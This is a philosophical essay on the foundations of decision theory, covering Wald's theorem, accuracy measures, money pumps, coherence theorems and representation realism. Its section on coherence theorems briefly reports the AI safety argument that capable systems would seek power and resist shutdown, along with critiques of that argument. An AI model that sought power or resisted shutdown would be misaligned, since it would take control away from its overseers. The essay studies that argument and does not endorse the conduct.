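Wald's theorem shows that this match is general. In a problem with finitely many states and acts, where the agent can also randomise among the acts, an option maximises expected utility for at least one probability function if no other option beats it in every state. Conversely, an option that another beats in every state cannot maximise expected utility, because its average is lower whatever the probabilities. Statisticians call a class of options complete if, for every option outside it, some option inside is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. By Wald's theorem, the options that maximise expected utility for some belief form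 a complete class. In Wald's applications, the options are rules for acting on data and the states are possible values of an unknown quantity. When there are infinitely many states, the class may also have to include limits of rules that maximise expected utility for some belief.

We can see why the theorem holds by plotting each option as a point, with its utility in rain on one axis and its utility in dry weather on the other. The acts and their mixtures form a solid shape. If an option is undominated, no point of the shape lies both above it and to its right, so we can draw a straight line through it with the whole shape on one side. The slope of the line gives a probability of rain. The improved mixed stock is at a corner, (6, 6), so many such lines pass through it. The steepest gives a probability of 0.6 and the shallowest 0.4.

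The theorem uses the known chances of the coin, though it assumes no probabilities for the weather. Without randomisation, the original mixed stock would be undominated but would not be best under any belief. The theorem also assumes that the stallholder values a coin toss at its average utility, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms were supposed to establish. In the forum discussion *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, one participant prefers Wald's theorem and the Dutch book theorems to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, because they derive an agent's probabilities. Another replies that a well-tested coin is enough to measure those probabilities, much as Anscombe and Aumann's roulette wheel was. Wald's theorem also requires a coin with known chances.

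The belief we derive also depends on how we compare utilities between states. Suppose we double every utility in the rain. Umbrellas are then worth 20 and 0, sun hats 0 and 10, and the improved mixed stock 12 and 6. The same options remain undominated, because dominance compares options only within a state, and doubling doesn't change their order there. But the mixed stock is now best when the probability of rain is between 0.25 and about 0.43, so a belief of 0.5 no longer explains her choice. We need to know which scale is right before we can say what she believes, and as with bets, we can't learn that from her choices.

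She can avoid dominated acts in each decision without having a single belief about rain. Suppose she has two stalls in the same town and stocks one with umbrellas and the other with sun hats. Neither choice is dominated, but umbrellas are best only if the probability of rain is at least 0.6, and sun hats only if it is at most 0.4. Together, the stalls earn her 10 whatever the weather, while a mixed stock on both would earn 12. So if we treat the two choices as one act, that act is dominated, and the theorem does require a single belief for the whole plan. This assumes that the utilities of the two stalls can be added, much as the Dutch book argument assumes that the values of separate bets can.

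### Accuracy

Joyce argued in 1998 that beliefs which break the rules of probability are further from the truth than they need to be, and that this fault has nothing to do with betting or any other choice.

The Brier score is a common measure of this distance. The ideal belief in a proposition is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. We square the difference between each belief and its ideal, then add up the squares, so a lower score is better.

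| Beliefs in rain and in dry weather | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |

Beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5 are therefore more accurate whatever the weather. If we plot pairs of beliefs as points, the pairs that add up to 1 lie on the line between the two ideal points, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Moving from any other point to the nearest point on this line brings us closer to both ends.

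*Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) states the general theorem for any measure of accuracy that is continuous and strictly proper. A measure is strictly proper if anyone whose beliefs are probabilities expects her own beliefs to score better than any others. For any set of beliefs that breaks the rules of probability, some probability function is more accurate in every state. If a set of beliefs obeys the rules, no other set of beliefs about the same propositions is more accurate in every state.

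This argument does not refer to money, outcomes or preferences, so it avoids the Dutch book argument's assumptions about them. But it uses a number for how good it is to have particular beliefs in a particular state of the world, which philosophers call an epistemic utility. It also relies on the rule that we should not choose a dominated option.

### Does accuracy bring a value back in?

The measure has to weigh one error against another. If it rains, changing from 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.5 and 0.5 moves the walker's belief in rain 0.1 further from the truth and her belief in dry weather 0.1 closer. This improves her Brier score because squaring makes a reduction in a large error count for more than an equal increase in a small one. If we simply add the errors, both pairs of beliefs total 1. If we add their square roots, 0.6 and 0.6 has a slightly lower total whether or not it rains, 1.407 against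 1.414, and so counts as more accurate.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, shows how much can depend on this choice. Someone will draw a ball at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. If we add the errors, a belief of 1/3 in each colour has a total error of 4/3, while a belief of 0 in each has a total error of 1, whichever ball is drawn. By this measure, someone certain that no colour will be drawn is more accurate than someone who follows the known chances.

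Requiring a strictly proper measure excludes this result, but the requirement needs its own justification. Joyce argued in 2009 that for every probability function, some possible evidence would make it the only rational set of beliefs. Someone with that evidence should rate her own beliefs above all others, and only a strictly proper measure guarantees that she will. Joyce's premise is plausible for a coin with a known chance of heads. But it is a claim about what evidence supports, and Levinstein doubts that accuracy alone can justify the requirement.

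Evidence can also compete with accuracy. Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson imagine someone who knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and who believes heads to degree 0.7 and tails to degree 0.6. Under the Brier score, any pair of beliefs that is more accurate however the coin lands has a different value for heads. She might reasonably refuse to give up a belief that matches the known chance. The accuracy argument shows that her beliefs are irrational only if accuracy takes priority over matching the evidence, though she could satisfy both demands by changing her belief in tails to 0.3.

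Choosing a measure also means deciding how much having an opinion is worth. A person who believes in rain to degree 0.5 and has no opinion about dry weather has a Brier score of 0.25, which is lower, and so better, than the 0.50 she would get by adding a belief of 0.5 in dry weather. If we compared average scores instead of totals, she would do best to give up both beliefs and keep only a certainty that it will either rain or not. Jennifer Carr has compared this to the question in population ethics of whether to judge a population by its total or its average welfare. The question doesn't arise in the accuracy argument, which compares only beliefs about the same propositions.

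Some propositions also matter more than others, and how much they matter can depend on the state. Levinstein (2018), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, argues that the usual measures cannot allow for this. If you meet someone and fall in love, beliefs about that person's well-being become very important, while in a world where you never meet, they hardly matter. This resembles state-dependent utility, and it can reverse the argument's conclusion. Suppose the walker's belief in dry weather matters four times as much if the day is dry, and everything else matters equally. Beliefs of 0.5 and 0.5 then score 0.50 in the rain and 1.25 in the dry. Beliefs of 0.7 in rain and 0.6 in dry weather score 0.45 and 1.13, so they are better in both states even though they add up to 1.3. (If both of her beliefs became four times as important in the dry, 0.5 and 0.5 would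 still beat 0.6 and 0.6, because we would multiply both scores for that state by the same number.)

Like Savage's formula, the argument requires the state not to depend on the option chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mind-reader who controls whether a proposition is true. She makes it true if your beliefs in it and its negation are exactly 0.8 and 0.1. Otherwise, she makes it false if you believe it to a degree above 0.5, and true if you don't. Beliefs of 0.85 and 0.15 have a better Brier score than 0.8 and 0.1 whether the proposition is true or false. But if you adopt them, the mind-reader makes the proposition false and you score 1.445, while beliefs of 0.8 and 0.1 would have scored 0.05. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew accept that in such a case you should keep 0.8 and 0.1, even though these beliefs break the rules of probability.

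*Epistemic Decision Theory's Reckoning* (Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler, 2019) questions whether we may use numbers for epistemic value at all. It argues that defenders of accuracy need their own representation theorem and cannot get one by the methods of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage or Jeffrey. Dominance needs only a ranking of beliefs within each state, but even that ranking requires a way to weigh one error against another, as the walker's two errors show.

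Levinstein instead derives the measure from ordinary utility, using a theorem Mark Schervish published in 1989. On this account, a belief is valuable because it helps us make good decisions. The walker takes her umbrella if her probability of rain is above 0.25. She loses 2 if she carries it and the day stays dry, and 6 if she leaves it at home and it rains. Beliefs of 0.3 and 0.9 serve her equally well in this decision. But she may also have to decide whether to cancel a picnic or buy tickets for a match, and each decision has its own threshold.

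Before she knows which decision she will face, she can score each belief by averaging the losses it might cause. Suppose she considers every threshold from 0 to 1 equally likely and the stakes equal. If it rains and her belief in rain was 0.6, she will have chosen wrongly wherever the threshold was above 0.6. Her loss falls steadily from 0.4 at a threshold of 0.6 to 0 at a threshold of 1, so the average is the area of a triangle, 0.4 × 0.4 / 2 = 0.08. This is half the square of her error, and in general the method gives half the Brier score. If she expects to face different decisions, she will get a different measure. For fire insurance, the difference between a 1 per cent and a 0.01 per cent chance of a fire matters a great deal, so her measure should be more sensitive to small probabilities. Schervish's theorem shows that the measure is strictly proper as long as she doesn't rule out any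 range of thresholds.

This explains why an expected-utility maximiser would use a strictly proper measure, and which one she should use. But it relies on her utilities, including how a loss of 6 in the rain compares with a loss of 2 in the dry. It also cannot be used to persuade someone with beliefs of 0.6 and 0.6 to change them, because Levinstein assumes that the agent's beliefs are probabilities. He assumes this because she would otherwise be vulnerable to Dutch books.

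## Do exploitation arguments show that an agent must have a utility function?

Dutch book arguments concern an agent's beliefs. Philosophers apply the same idea to preferences with money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. An agent that obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms has a utility function. If every violation of those axioms exposed an agent to a money pump, we would have a reason to obey them even if we did not find them obvious.

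### Cyclic preferences

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells the earliest example, from 1955. A dean can offer a scholar three contracts.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | Full professor | $5,000 |
| *B* | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| *C* | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

She prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, because each time the higher rank costs her only $500. But she prefers *C* to *A*, because $1,000 matters more to her than rank. She starts with *A*, and the dean charges her $20 for each swap she chooses to make. She swaps *A* for *C*, then *C* for *B*, then *B* for *A*. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades.

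We have assumed that the dean can offer her the contracts two at a time, that each preference is worth at least $20 to her, and that her preferences stay the same throughout. We have also assumed that she treats each trade as if it were her last, which the forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* (2024) finds unrealistic. If she knows all three offers in advance, she can see that after swapping *C* for *B* she will pay to return to *A*, ending up with $60 less than she started with. She prefers to stop at *C*, having paid $20 for a contract she likes better than *A*.

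Foresight does not protect her from every series of offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, describe one that works even if she plans ahead. The dean makes up to three offers and stops as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep *A*.
2. Swap *A* for *B*, free of charge.
3. Swap *A* for *C*, free of charge.

She would accept the third offer, so refusing the second means getting *C*. She prefers *B* to *C*, so she would accept the second, and refusing the first means getting *B*. She prefers *A* to *B* even after paying $20, so she pays. Yet she could have kept *A* for nothing by refusing all three offers. With more rounds of offers, Gustafsson can raise the price above $1,000,000, provided small sums do not affect her preferences between the contracts.

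She will probably never meet such a dean, but Gustafsson thinks this is irrelevant, because whether her preferences are rational should not depend on which situations she happens to face. He also assumes what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that only the options she can still reach should affect her choice. Much of the dispute about the other axioms depends on this principle.

Neither pump involves any uncertainty about the world. The scholar knows what each contract pays and has to predict only her own later choices. We therefore cannot infer from the argument how likely she thinks anything is, or that she has a probability function.

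The classic money pump argument does not by itself show that an agent must have a utility function. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that it covers only cycles of strict preference. Suppose someone likes sweet coffee but cannot taste the difference a single lump of sugar makes. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. No utility function fits these preferences, because one lump and three would both need the same utility as two. But she won't pay to swap between cups she likes equally, so the pump fails.

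Gustafsson's solution is to offer her gambles in which the number of lumps depends on which of three events occurs.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Second gamble | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
| Third gamble | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

The first gamble is better than the second in event 1 and equally good in the other two events. Likewise, the second is better than the third in event 3, and the third is better than the first in event 2. If she prefers a gamble that is better in one event and at least as good in the rest, her preferences among the gambles form a strict cycle, and the money pump works again.

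That condition is close to Savage's sure-thing principle, so this defence of transitivity seems to rely partly on independence, an axiom that still needs defending. Gustafsson acknowledges the worry but replies that he can answer the usual counterexamples to the condition without assuming transitivity.

### Completeness

Suppose someone has a ticket for a free trip to Austin, could have one to Boston instead, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, a small charge for one trip would make her prefer the other. But suppose she would still have no preference if either trip cost up to $40 and the other stayed free. Gustafsson calls this a preferential gap. It violates completeness, because she neither prefers one trip to the other nor is indifferent between them.

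Philosophers have long used small changes like this to argue that preferences can be incomplete. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out the exact conditions under which such arguments succeed. They find that the arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and arguably do so only if the preferences are complete. If the traveller's preferences were complete, for example, she would have to be indifferent between Boston and Austin, whether or not Austin came with a $20 charge. But she prefers Austin without the charge, so her preferences would violate transitivity.

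The simplest pump against her has two steps. She swaps Austin for Boston, then swaps Boston for Austin with a $20 charge. Neither swap goes against her preferences, and she has paid $20 for the trip she started with. But nothing in her preferences makes her accept either swap. Gustafsson therefore constructs a longer series, which again stops as soon as she accepts an offer:

1. Pay $20 and keep Austin.
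2. Pay $40 and keep Austin.
3. Swap Austin for Boston, free of charge.
4. Swap Austin for Boston and pay $20.

He argues that she should follow a rule of precaution, under which she does not continue if she might end up with something worse than she can have now and cannot end up with anything better. At the fourth offer she might choose either Austin or Boston with the charge. Refusing the third offer could therefore cost her $20 and could not get her anything she prefers to a free trip to Boston, so she would accept it. At the second offer she would then be choosing between paying $40 for Austin and going to Boston, and might choose either. So refusing the first offer could leave her paying $40 instead of $20 and could not get her anything she prefers. She therefore pays the $20 under this rule, although she could have kept Austin for free.

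Gustafsson derives the rule from the two-step pump. Someone who gives up Austin and then pays $20 to get it back has acted irrationally, so at least one of her two choices must be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then the free trip to Austin is no longer available and giving it up is a sunk cost, so it must be the first. The first choice is irrational even if she goes on to keep Boston, since the rationality of a choice should not depend on what she in fact does later.

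In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed that the traveller can avoid exploitation by adopting a policy of never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. In the two-step pump, she may swap Austin for Boston, but will not then pay to swap back. In the longer series, she can safely refuse the first offer, because the policy then stops her from paying $40 at the second. She ends up with one of the trips and pays nothing.

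The policy never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. Suppose she turns down *X* to reach a choice between *Y* and *Z*, and the policy then rules out *Y* because it is worse than *X*. Choosing *Z* would go against her preferences only if *Z* were worse than *Y*. But then, by transitivity, *Z* would also be worse than *X*, and she would have taken *X* because she could foresee that both alternatives were worse.

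This policy violates Decision-Tree Separability, because it makes her choice depend on options that are no longer available. Gustafsson would say that she is letting a sunk cost influence her. That is a serious objection if we want to know what rationality requires, but it matters less if we want to predict whether capable agents will have complete preferences. An agent that remembers what it has refused can have incomplete preferences without losing anything.

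Some policies that prevent exploitation also make the agent miss out on gains. John Wentworth suggested that an agent with incomplete preferences could trade only for things it strictly prefers to what it has. Such an agent would never pay to get Austin back, but it would also refuse to swap Austin for Boston even when it could then swap Boston for Austin plus $20, so it would miss out on the $20.

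Some critics reply to Thornley that the traveller's policy effectively makes her preferences complete. If she swaps Austin for Boston and refuses to pay to swap back, she behaves like someone who likes Boston at least as much. On this view, decision theory is about what an agent does, and how it represents its preferences internally is irrelevant. The critics are right that a complete ranking can describe her behaviour within one series of offers. She never ends up with anything worse than an option she turned down, so some complete ranking puts her final choice at or above every option she rejected.

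An agent's choices across several series of trades can show that she lacks a single utility function. Suppose she sometimes swaps Austin for Boston and sometimes Boston for Austin, so she seems to prefer neither. If she were indifferent, she would always swap Boston for Austin plus a dollar. If she sometimes refuses that trade, no single ranking fits all her choices. One critic suggests that she may behave as if she rolled a die to pick a utility function before each series and then kept to it, which is a weaker condition than having one utility function.

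Another objection is that no agent with limited time could rank every pair of options. Gustafsson answers that completeness requires only a procedure for ranking options when the need arises, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. But the procedure must give consistent answers, and an agent that fills in missing preferences hastily may end up with cyclic preferences.

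### Independence

*Money-Pump Arguments* also gives a money pump against agents who violate independence by reversing their preference between two lotteries when both are mixed with a third. We can apply it to the agent with Buchak's risk function who would rather not learn whether the winning Allais ticket is above 89.

She holds a guaranteed million. She knows that a trader will make her up to two offers:

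1. Before the draw, she can pay a small fee to be left alone.
2. If she refuses and the winning ticket is above 89, she can swap her million for a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million.

She will accept the second offer if she gets it, so refusing the first amounts to choosing the riskier of Allais's first two options. Before the draw, she values that option at 0.9901 and the sure million at 1. If the fee lowers her utility by 0.005, paying it leaves her with 0.995, so she pays. But she could have kept the whole million by refusing both offers.

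Unlike the money pump against cyclic preferences, this one needs probabilities. She prefers a sure million to one gamble and a different gamble to a sure million, and we cannot describe those preferences without stating the chances in each gamble.

She can escape by resolute choice, deciding before the draw to refuse both offers and then keeping to that plan. Gustafsson again rejects this on the grounds that only the options still open should matter once the ticket turns out to be above 89. Resolute choice is also more demanding than Thornley's policy. It requires her to turn down a gamble that she now prefers to her million, whereas the traveller with a gap between Austin and Boston never has to act against a preference.

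This pump works without assuming completeness, but it rules out only outright reversals of preference. Expected utility theory also requires that someone who prefers one lottery to another does not become indifferent between them, or unable to compare them, when both are mixed with a third. To rule out those cases, Gustafsson assumes completeness, transitivity and a further dominance principle. If his argument for completeness fails, his argument for this stronger form of independence fails too. He finds only something close to a money pump for continuity, the remaining axiom, and that argument relies on all the other axioms.

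The forum post *Money pumping* sketches a result in the other direction, that obeying independence gives an agent some protection against money pumps. If such an agent trades one lottery for another that it prefers, at least one outcome of the draw will leave it better off than if it had not traded, so a series of these trades cannot be certain to return it to where it started. Other ways of choosing may also give this protection.

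### The dispute over coherence theorems

A dominated strategy is a plan that is worse than another available plan in some way the agent cares about, and better in none. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, has claimed that a large family of "coherence theorems" shows that agents that avoid such strategies can be described as maximising expected utility. People worried about advanced AI have used this claim to predict that a sufficiently capable system will be an expected-utility maximiser, since it will not waste what it values. They often add that such a system would seek power and resist being shut down.

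Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows that an agent must be representable as an expected-utility maximiser to avoid dominated strategies. The theorems usually cited for this claim do not establish it.

| Theorem | What we assume | What we derive | Does it concern avoidable losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Probabilities, and axioms about preferences | Utilities | No |
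| Savage | Axioms about preferences | Probabilities and utilities | No |
| Bolker–Jeffrey | Axioms about preferences | Probabilities and utilities, though not uniquely | No |
| Dutch book | A link between beliefs and fair prices | Rules for beliefs | Yes |
| Complete class | Utilities | Probabilities | Yes |

The first three theorems start from axioms about preferences and do not involve losses. The last two concern losses, but Dutch books do not restrict preferences between outcomes, and the complete class theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Gustafsson's money pumps come closest to what Yudkowsky described, but they depend on disputable principles such as Decision-Tree Separability.

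Some defenders of coherence arguments would exclude von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem anyway, because it assumes the probabilities. They think a real coherence theorem should derive an agent's probabilities from the fact that it wastes nothing. That demand is reasonable, but the theorems in the table that derive probabilities from avoiding losses assume the utilities, or prices that depend on them. Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities, but only by assuming that the agent's preferences obey his postulates.

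Other critics think Thornley has mostly found a fault in how people summarise the theorems, because informal summaries leave out some of the assumptions. Thornley accepts the more careful claim that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if it has complete and transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies. One critic also proved a simple money-pump theorem, showing that if an agent puts a price on every switch between possible worlds, and no series of switches can extract money from it, then its preferences have no cycles. Thornley replies that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. The critic concedes that an agent with a price for every switch already has complete preferences.

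The remaining disagreement is therefore about completeness. Some critics doubt that a powerful and useful system would have gaps in its preferences, and ask for a realistic example. Others suggest a market, or an AI system trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations. In such a situation, the AI system would do nothing whichever of several trades we offered it, even if we slightly improved one of them.

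### Any behaviour maximises some utility

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, argues that even if a capable agent must maximise some utility function, this tells us nothing about how it will behave. Suppose we know what an agent would do after every possible history of the world. We can then define a utility function over histories and acts:

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would do *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

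The agent gets 1 at every step and would get less from any other course of action. This works for a robot that only twitches, or for an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A". It even works for the scholar who pays the dean $60. She gets 3 for her three trades and would have got at most 2 if she had refused any of them.

Beliefs make no difference to this calculation. If the walker takes her umbrella today, we can give that act a utility of 1 whatever the weather. Her choice then fits any probability of rain, and the utility function only redescribes what she does.

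Shah's method works because each history includes the agent's acts. In Savage's theory, different acts can lead to the same outcome, so an agent's preferences between some acts limit what she can consistently prefer among others. If the outcome includes the act, no two acts share an outcome, and each choice can have its own utility.

The argument has content only if we describe outcomes independently of the acts that led to them. Suppose the scholar's outcomes are just contracts, and she strictly prefers each contract she trades for. If the dean charges nothing, her three trades require *U*(*C*) > *U*(*A*), *U*(*B*) > *U*(*C*) and *U*(*A*) > *U*(*B*). These imply that *U*(*A*) is greater than itself, so no utility function fits. If the dean charges $20 a trade and we include money in the outcomes, a utility function can fit, but only if she prefers having *A* and $60 less to having *A* and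 all her money. To rule that out, we also have to assume she prefers more money to less.

Shah notes that utility functions over momentary states of the world cannot capture everything we care about, and that we have no reason to assume an AI system will have one. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up back where she started, but with less money. The airline has not exploited her, because she wanted to spend time in Paris. Her outcomes must therefore include part of her history. If they include all of it, though, nobody can be exploited. Much like Broome, Gustafsson separates two outcomes only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other, so we must already know which preferences are rational to apply this test.

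### Pressure to become coherent

Grace accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but denies that this makes coherence uninformative about behaviour. Coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without making the others impossible. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on its actual preferences, not only on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits what it does.

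Her example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week without the mornings it paid extra for, when it could have kept the original $5 membership. We could say that the program likes prices whose prime factors have a larger sum. But if it was built to value money and gym access, and weighs them inconsistently in different comparisons, it has a reason to change by its own standards. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and more coherent programs may outcompete it.

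Grace expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. An agent that will trade a red ball for anything from 10 to 15 blue balls is more likely to settle on a rate of 12 than to start wanting one particular sequence of trades. It will then waste less, and so more effectively pursue what it already wanted.

She offers this as a guess and does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent, and many still make Allais's choices. She also doubts that an incoherent agent should always want, by its own standards, to become coherent. An agent with nothing like preferences, such as a robot that merely twitches, may have no internal pressure to do so.

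The pressure also depends on which axiom the agent violates. The scholar with cyclic preferences can lose money, so she has a reason to change them. The traveller who follows Thornley's policy loses nothing by having no preference between Austin and Boston, so she doesn't need to form one to avoid waste.

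## Is the division a fact about the agent or only about the description?

If an agent obeys all of Savage's postulates, we can describe it as an expected-utility maximiser. This leaves open whether it actually has probabilities and utilities. Realists think that it does, much as a gas has a temperature, and that its preferences help us measure these quantities. Others think the numbers are only a convenient way to summarise its preferences.

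### Beliefs on a scale from 1 to 10

We can change the walker's beliefs without changing her choices if we also rescale her utilities in each state. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, left the utilities alone and changed the choice rule instead. His scale of belief runs from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain:

*b*(*X*) = 9 × *P*(*X*) + 1

The walker's belief in rain is then 3.7 and her belief in dry weather is 7.3. These add up to 11, although certainty is only 10, so they break the rules of probability. The new choice rule multiplies her belief in each state by the utility of the outcome, subtracts that utility, and adds up the results:

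- Take the umbrella: (3.7 × 6 − 6) + (7.3 × 8 − 8) = 66.6
- Leave it: (3.7 × 0 − 0) + (7.3 × 10 − 10) = 63

Both totals are nine times the original expected utilities of 7.4 and 7.0. Every other act's expected utility is also multiplied by nine, so her ranking is unchanged.

If we change the scale for beliefs, we also have to change the rule that combines them with utilities. If her probability of rain were 0.2, her beliefs on the new scale would be 2.8 for rain and 8.2 for no rain. Multiplying these by the utilities and adding would give 82.4 for taking the umbrella and 82 for leaving it, so she would take it. But an expected-utility maximiser who gave rain a probability of 0.2 would leave it.

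Zynda concludes that we can represent someone as having probabilities even if they don't have them. We can argue from a representation theorem to the claim that rational beliefs are probabilities only if we treat the numbers as mere description, limit ourselves to claims about which events the person thinks more likely, or find another reason, such as simplicity, to prefer the usual representation.

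A realist might reply that Zynda has only changed the units. *P* and *b* agree about which events are more likely, and we can translate either into the other. We can even translate the addition rule, since *b*(*A* or *B*) = *b*(*A*) + *b*(*B*) − 1 when *A* and *B* cannot both be true. Edward Elliott's draft *Realism and representations in decision theory* discusses the question this raises for realists of when two representations describe different minds and when they describe the same one in different ways.

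Two descriptions of an agent can fit the same preferences without being equivalent. Given suitable utilities, the walker's preferences fit a belief in rain of either 0.3 or 0.6, but she expects dry weather at 0.3 and rain at 0.6. Zynda's change of scale never reverses which outcome she considers more likely, so it seems to be a change of units. It still shows that whether her numbers add up like probabilities depends partly on which choice rule we pair them with.

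### A formula that fits every preference

Chu and Halpern prove in *Great Expectations. Part I* that generalised expected utility can represent every preference relation on Savage's acts, however irrational. In their generalisation, beliefs and utilities don't have to be numbers. Beliefs can be "unlikely" or "very likely", and utilities can be "bad" or "better". Multiplication, addition and the ordering of numbers are replaced by any operations and ordering that meet a few weak conditions.

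In the proof, each event is its own degree of belief and each outcome is its own utility. "Multiplying" an event by an outcome means pairing them, and "adding" means listing the pairs together. The generalised expected utility of taking the umbrella is the list (rain, sheltered), (dry weather, dry but carrying it). This list is just a description of the act, so each act is its own expected utility. We can then rank one description above another whenever the agent prefers the first act to the second. The construction works for people who make Allais's choices, and even for the scholar whose preferences among three contracts run in a circle.

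This representation is not unique. Even an agent that obeys all of Savage's postulates has many others if we allow values that are not ordinary numbers. Chu and Halpern also prove that for any set of acts, we can choose the beliefs and the operations in advance, then fit any preference relation by changing only the utilities. We could therefore describe a cautious person and a reckless one, or an optimist and a pessimist, as having the same beliefs.

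The theorem's one restriction is that the agent must be indifferent between acts that give the same outcome in every state. Suppose Alice has a red umbrella and a blue one, and the only outcomes are "getting wet" and "staying dry". Both umbrellas give the same outcome in every state, so if she prefers the red one, no beliefs and utilities can represent her preference. How much a representation rules out depends on how finely we describe the outcomes, as it does in Shah's argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function.

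Chu and Halpern see this generality as an advantage because they want a framework for comparing decision rules. Restrictions on preferences correspond to restrictions on the representation, and Chu and Halpern work out which restriction on the representation corresponds to each of Savage's postulates.

Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part II*, set a stricter test by comparing whole decision rules. One rule represents another only if it gives the same preferences for every set of beliefs and utilities. Their generalised rule passes this test for many decision rules but fails it for Choquet expected utility, in which degrees of belief need not be additive. The generalised rule can represent Choquet expected utility only if we may replace the beliefs and utilities with others that keep the same order.

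Choquet expected utility also lets us describe an agent with Buchak's risk function differently. If *r*(p) = p² and her probability of rain is 0.3, we can say that she believes in rain to degree 0.09 and in dry weather to degree 0.49, and has no risk function. The squaring is now part of her beliefs rather than the choice rule. Choquet's formula then assigns each act the same value as Buchak's does, so we cannot tell from her preferences between acts which description is right. We would need other evidence about her beliefs.

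### Holmes after a blow to the head

Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that representation theorems cannot tell us what beliefs and utilities are. Being able to represent an agent as having certain beliefs and utilities doesn't show that it has them, just as being able to represent a cash machine as a bank clerk doesn't make it one.

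Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, who begins as an expected-utility maximiser. A blow to the head gives him the beliefs and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences as they were. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he assigns high utility to endangering her, yet he still prefers a plan that keeps her safe. His preferences still obey the axioms, so the theorem assigns him his old beliefs and utilities, which he no longer has.

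Ruling out such a case requires a further assumption connecting preferences to states of mind. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this assumption is unjustified if it is an empirical claim, and that the resulting account is uninteresting if it is not. The simplest empirical version is that people's preferences obey the axioms and the derived numbers describe their actual beliefs and utilities. This would make everyone an expected-utility maximiser, but people often give in to temptations that they know are bad for them. It would also mean that preferences alone determine beliefs, although beliefs also affect fear, anger and much else. Many people would leave a room to avoid brushing a cockroach off a desk, even though they know it is harmless.

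The same gap weakens arguments that use these theorems to show how people should think. If everyone's preferences should obey the axioms, then everyone should be representable as having probabilistic beliefs and maximising expected utility. But Holmes meets that standard after his injury, even though he does not maximise expected utility by his actual beliefs and utilities.

One reply is that Holmes's condition is impossible, because a person's beliefs and utilities just are the ones that make the best sense of what he does. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this is an assumption of the kind they are asking about. Interpretation is more plausible when it draws on more than preferences. After the blow, Holmes would presumably make different predictions, give different reasons and be surprised by different things. An interpreter who took all this into account might well credit him with Moriarty's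 beliefs, but the representation theorem would then no longer determine what he believes.

Meacham and Weisberg would rather treat belief and utility as theoretical notions that psychologists have to investigate. They would defend the rules of rationality much as we defend moral principles, by weighing their advantages and our intuitions about cases. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that representation theorems do not show that the derived probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief. He would like to start with probabilities justified by accuracy, as in Joyce's argument, and derive rules for preference from them.

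A realist could also appeal to simplicity. Multiplying a probability by a utility is simpler than Zynda's rule, and much simpler than crediting Holmes with one set of attitudes and the preferences of another. Simplicity may be enough to choose between two descriptions of an agent that obeys the axioms, but it fails when we don't know how rational the agent is.

### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider a machine that observes a person to infer what she wants. They assume the machine already has a full description of her policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. It must divide this policy into a reward function, which plays the role of utility, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains everything else, including her choice rule, her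 false beliefs and her biases.

Any reward function fits the walker's policy, because we can always choose a planner that produces the policy from that function.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Usually picks the better act, with some biases | Staying dry with her hands free |
| Always picks the act with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
| Always picks the act with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else |
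| Does the same things whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Usually picks the worse act, with some biases | Getting soaked with her hands full |

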